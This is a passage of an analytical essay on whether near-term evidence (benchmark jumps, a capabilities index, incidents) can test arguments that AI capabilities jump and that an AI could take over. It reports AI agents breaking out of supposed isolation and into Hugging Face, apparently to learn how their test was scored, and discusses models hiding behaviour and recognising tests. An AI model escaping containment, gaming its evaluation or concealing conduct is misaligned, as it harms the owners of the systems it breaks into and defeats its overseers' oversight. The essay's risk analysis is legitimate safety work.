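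Very few people should be certain that near-term evidence is irrelevant. Most who find the discontinuity argument convincing would still have less confidence in audits if they failed on today's models, since a method that fails on a weak system is unlikely to work on a strong one. Success must then raise their confidence at least slightly, because the probabilities after success and failure, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the starting probability. Suppose the foundation gives audits a 0.90 chance of doing well on near-term models, and a failure would lower the audit claim's probability from 0.40 to 0.10. A success must then raise it to (0.40 − 0.10 × 0.10) / 0.90, or about 0.43. That rise is small, and most of the test's value lies in the chance of a failure.

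### What happened in 2026

In 2026, scores on individual benchmarks jumped while a broad measure of capability rose steadily. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best model scored 0.5 per cent on its puzzles when the test launched in March. The foundation's later reports give scores of 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in early September, using the test's neutral software.

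Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, by contrast, combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 about 13 months earlier. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch reports since September 2024. The index can detect a change of pace, since Epoch found that it rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. But it shows no jump comparable to the one on ARC-AGI-3.

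A model's test score can jump even when its underlying ability improves steadily. Suppose a puzzle takes ten steps and one mistake ruins it. As a model's accuracy on each step rises steadily from 59 to 95 per cent, the share of puzzles it solves rises from about 0.5 to about 60 per cent. This gives some support to the view that progress is gradual, but it also supports Yudkowsky's point about thresholds. If taking over the world requires many steps in a row, a system could go from almost no chance of success to a good one while its general ability rose at the usual rate.

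The year's unauthorised actions by AI systems also served as warnings, because they came well before any catastrophe and developers could still stop the systems involved. In one case, METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the break-in at Hugging Face, apparently to find out how their test was scored.

| | A leap on one benchmark | A steady combined index | Unauthorised actions by weaker agents |
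|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is gradual | Expected on new tests | Expected | Expected |
| Capabilities jump | Expected | Slightly surprising | Could happen either way |
| Behaviour changes once a system could win | Could happen either way | Could happen either way | Slightly surprising |
| Society gets only one attempt | Could happen either way | Could happen either way | Could happen either way |

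The steady index is only weak evidence against a sudden jump in capabilities, because anyone who expects one also expects most years to go by without it. The agents' behaviour shows that at least some dangerous conduct appears before a system can win, which is encouraging for people who hope to learn from weaker systems. It doesn't show that the worst conduct appears early, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face may have done so only because they were bad at judging what they could get away with.

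If developers train this behaviour away, the next few years will be harder to interpret. Yudkowsky warns that a problem suppressed by a first patch can return at higher levels of intelligence. If there are few reported incidents in 2028, the training may have worked, or the models may have become better at hiding the behaviour. Incident reports alone won't show which.

### Making the argument checkable

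The claim that AI capabilities will jump is the easiest of the three to turn into a question. For example, one could ask whether the best score on Epoch's index will rise by at least 30 points within any twelve months before the end of 2028. That threshold is illustrative and is about twice the recent pace. Suppose the chance of a yes is 0.20 if capabilities are going to jump and 0.04 if progress is gradual. Someone who gave a jump a probability of 0.50 would then raise it to 0.83 after a yes and lower it to 0.45 after a no. It would help to add Christiano's own test, which is whether a valuable application comes from outside the crowded parts of the field.

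Researchers can try to produce dangerous behaviour early by giving a weaker system what looks like a real chance to escape or take control. If the system takes the chance, that is clear evidence of danger, but a system that doesn't may be safe or may have recognised the test, as models increasingly can. MIRI's essay allows that producing problems early could help, but only if people correctly foresee which problems will appear later, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work on the stronger system.

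A third possibility is to test the claim that safety methods break as systems become more capable. Before training its next flagship model, a developer could write down a safety method and a limit on unauthorised actions. An outside evaluator could later check whether the unchanged method kept the new model within that limit. Repeating this for each new model would show how well methods carry over from one generation to the next.

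Changing anyone's mind would take a long time. Suppose a method has a 0.90 chance of holding up from one generation to the next if near-term evidence is relevant, and 0.80 if it isn't. If we start with a 50 per cent chance that the evidence is irrelevant, four successes in a row would lower that chance to 38 per cent. It would take ten to bring it below 25 per cent, where a yes to the restriction question would again justify expanding the campaign. Failures would be more informative, since each is twice as likely if the evidence is irrelevant. Two in a row would raise the chance from 50 to 80 per cent.

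Yudkowsky could reply that none of these steps resembles the last one, in which a system first has a real chance to defeat its creators. If only that step counts, nothing people see beforehand can be evidence against the argument. The argument might still be true, but people would have to judge it on its reasoning, including how much weight to put on the single example of human evolution. Someone who takes this position also can't cite the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence for the argument.

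Whatever chance of irrelevance the foundation chooses, it should record the figure with its other likelihoods before the restriction question opens in 2028.
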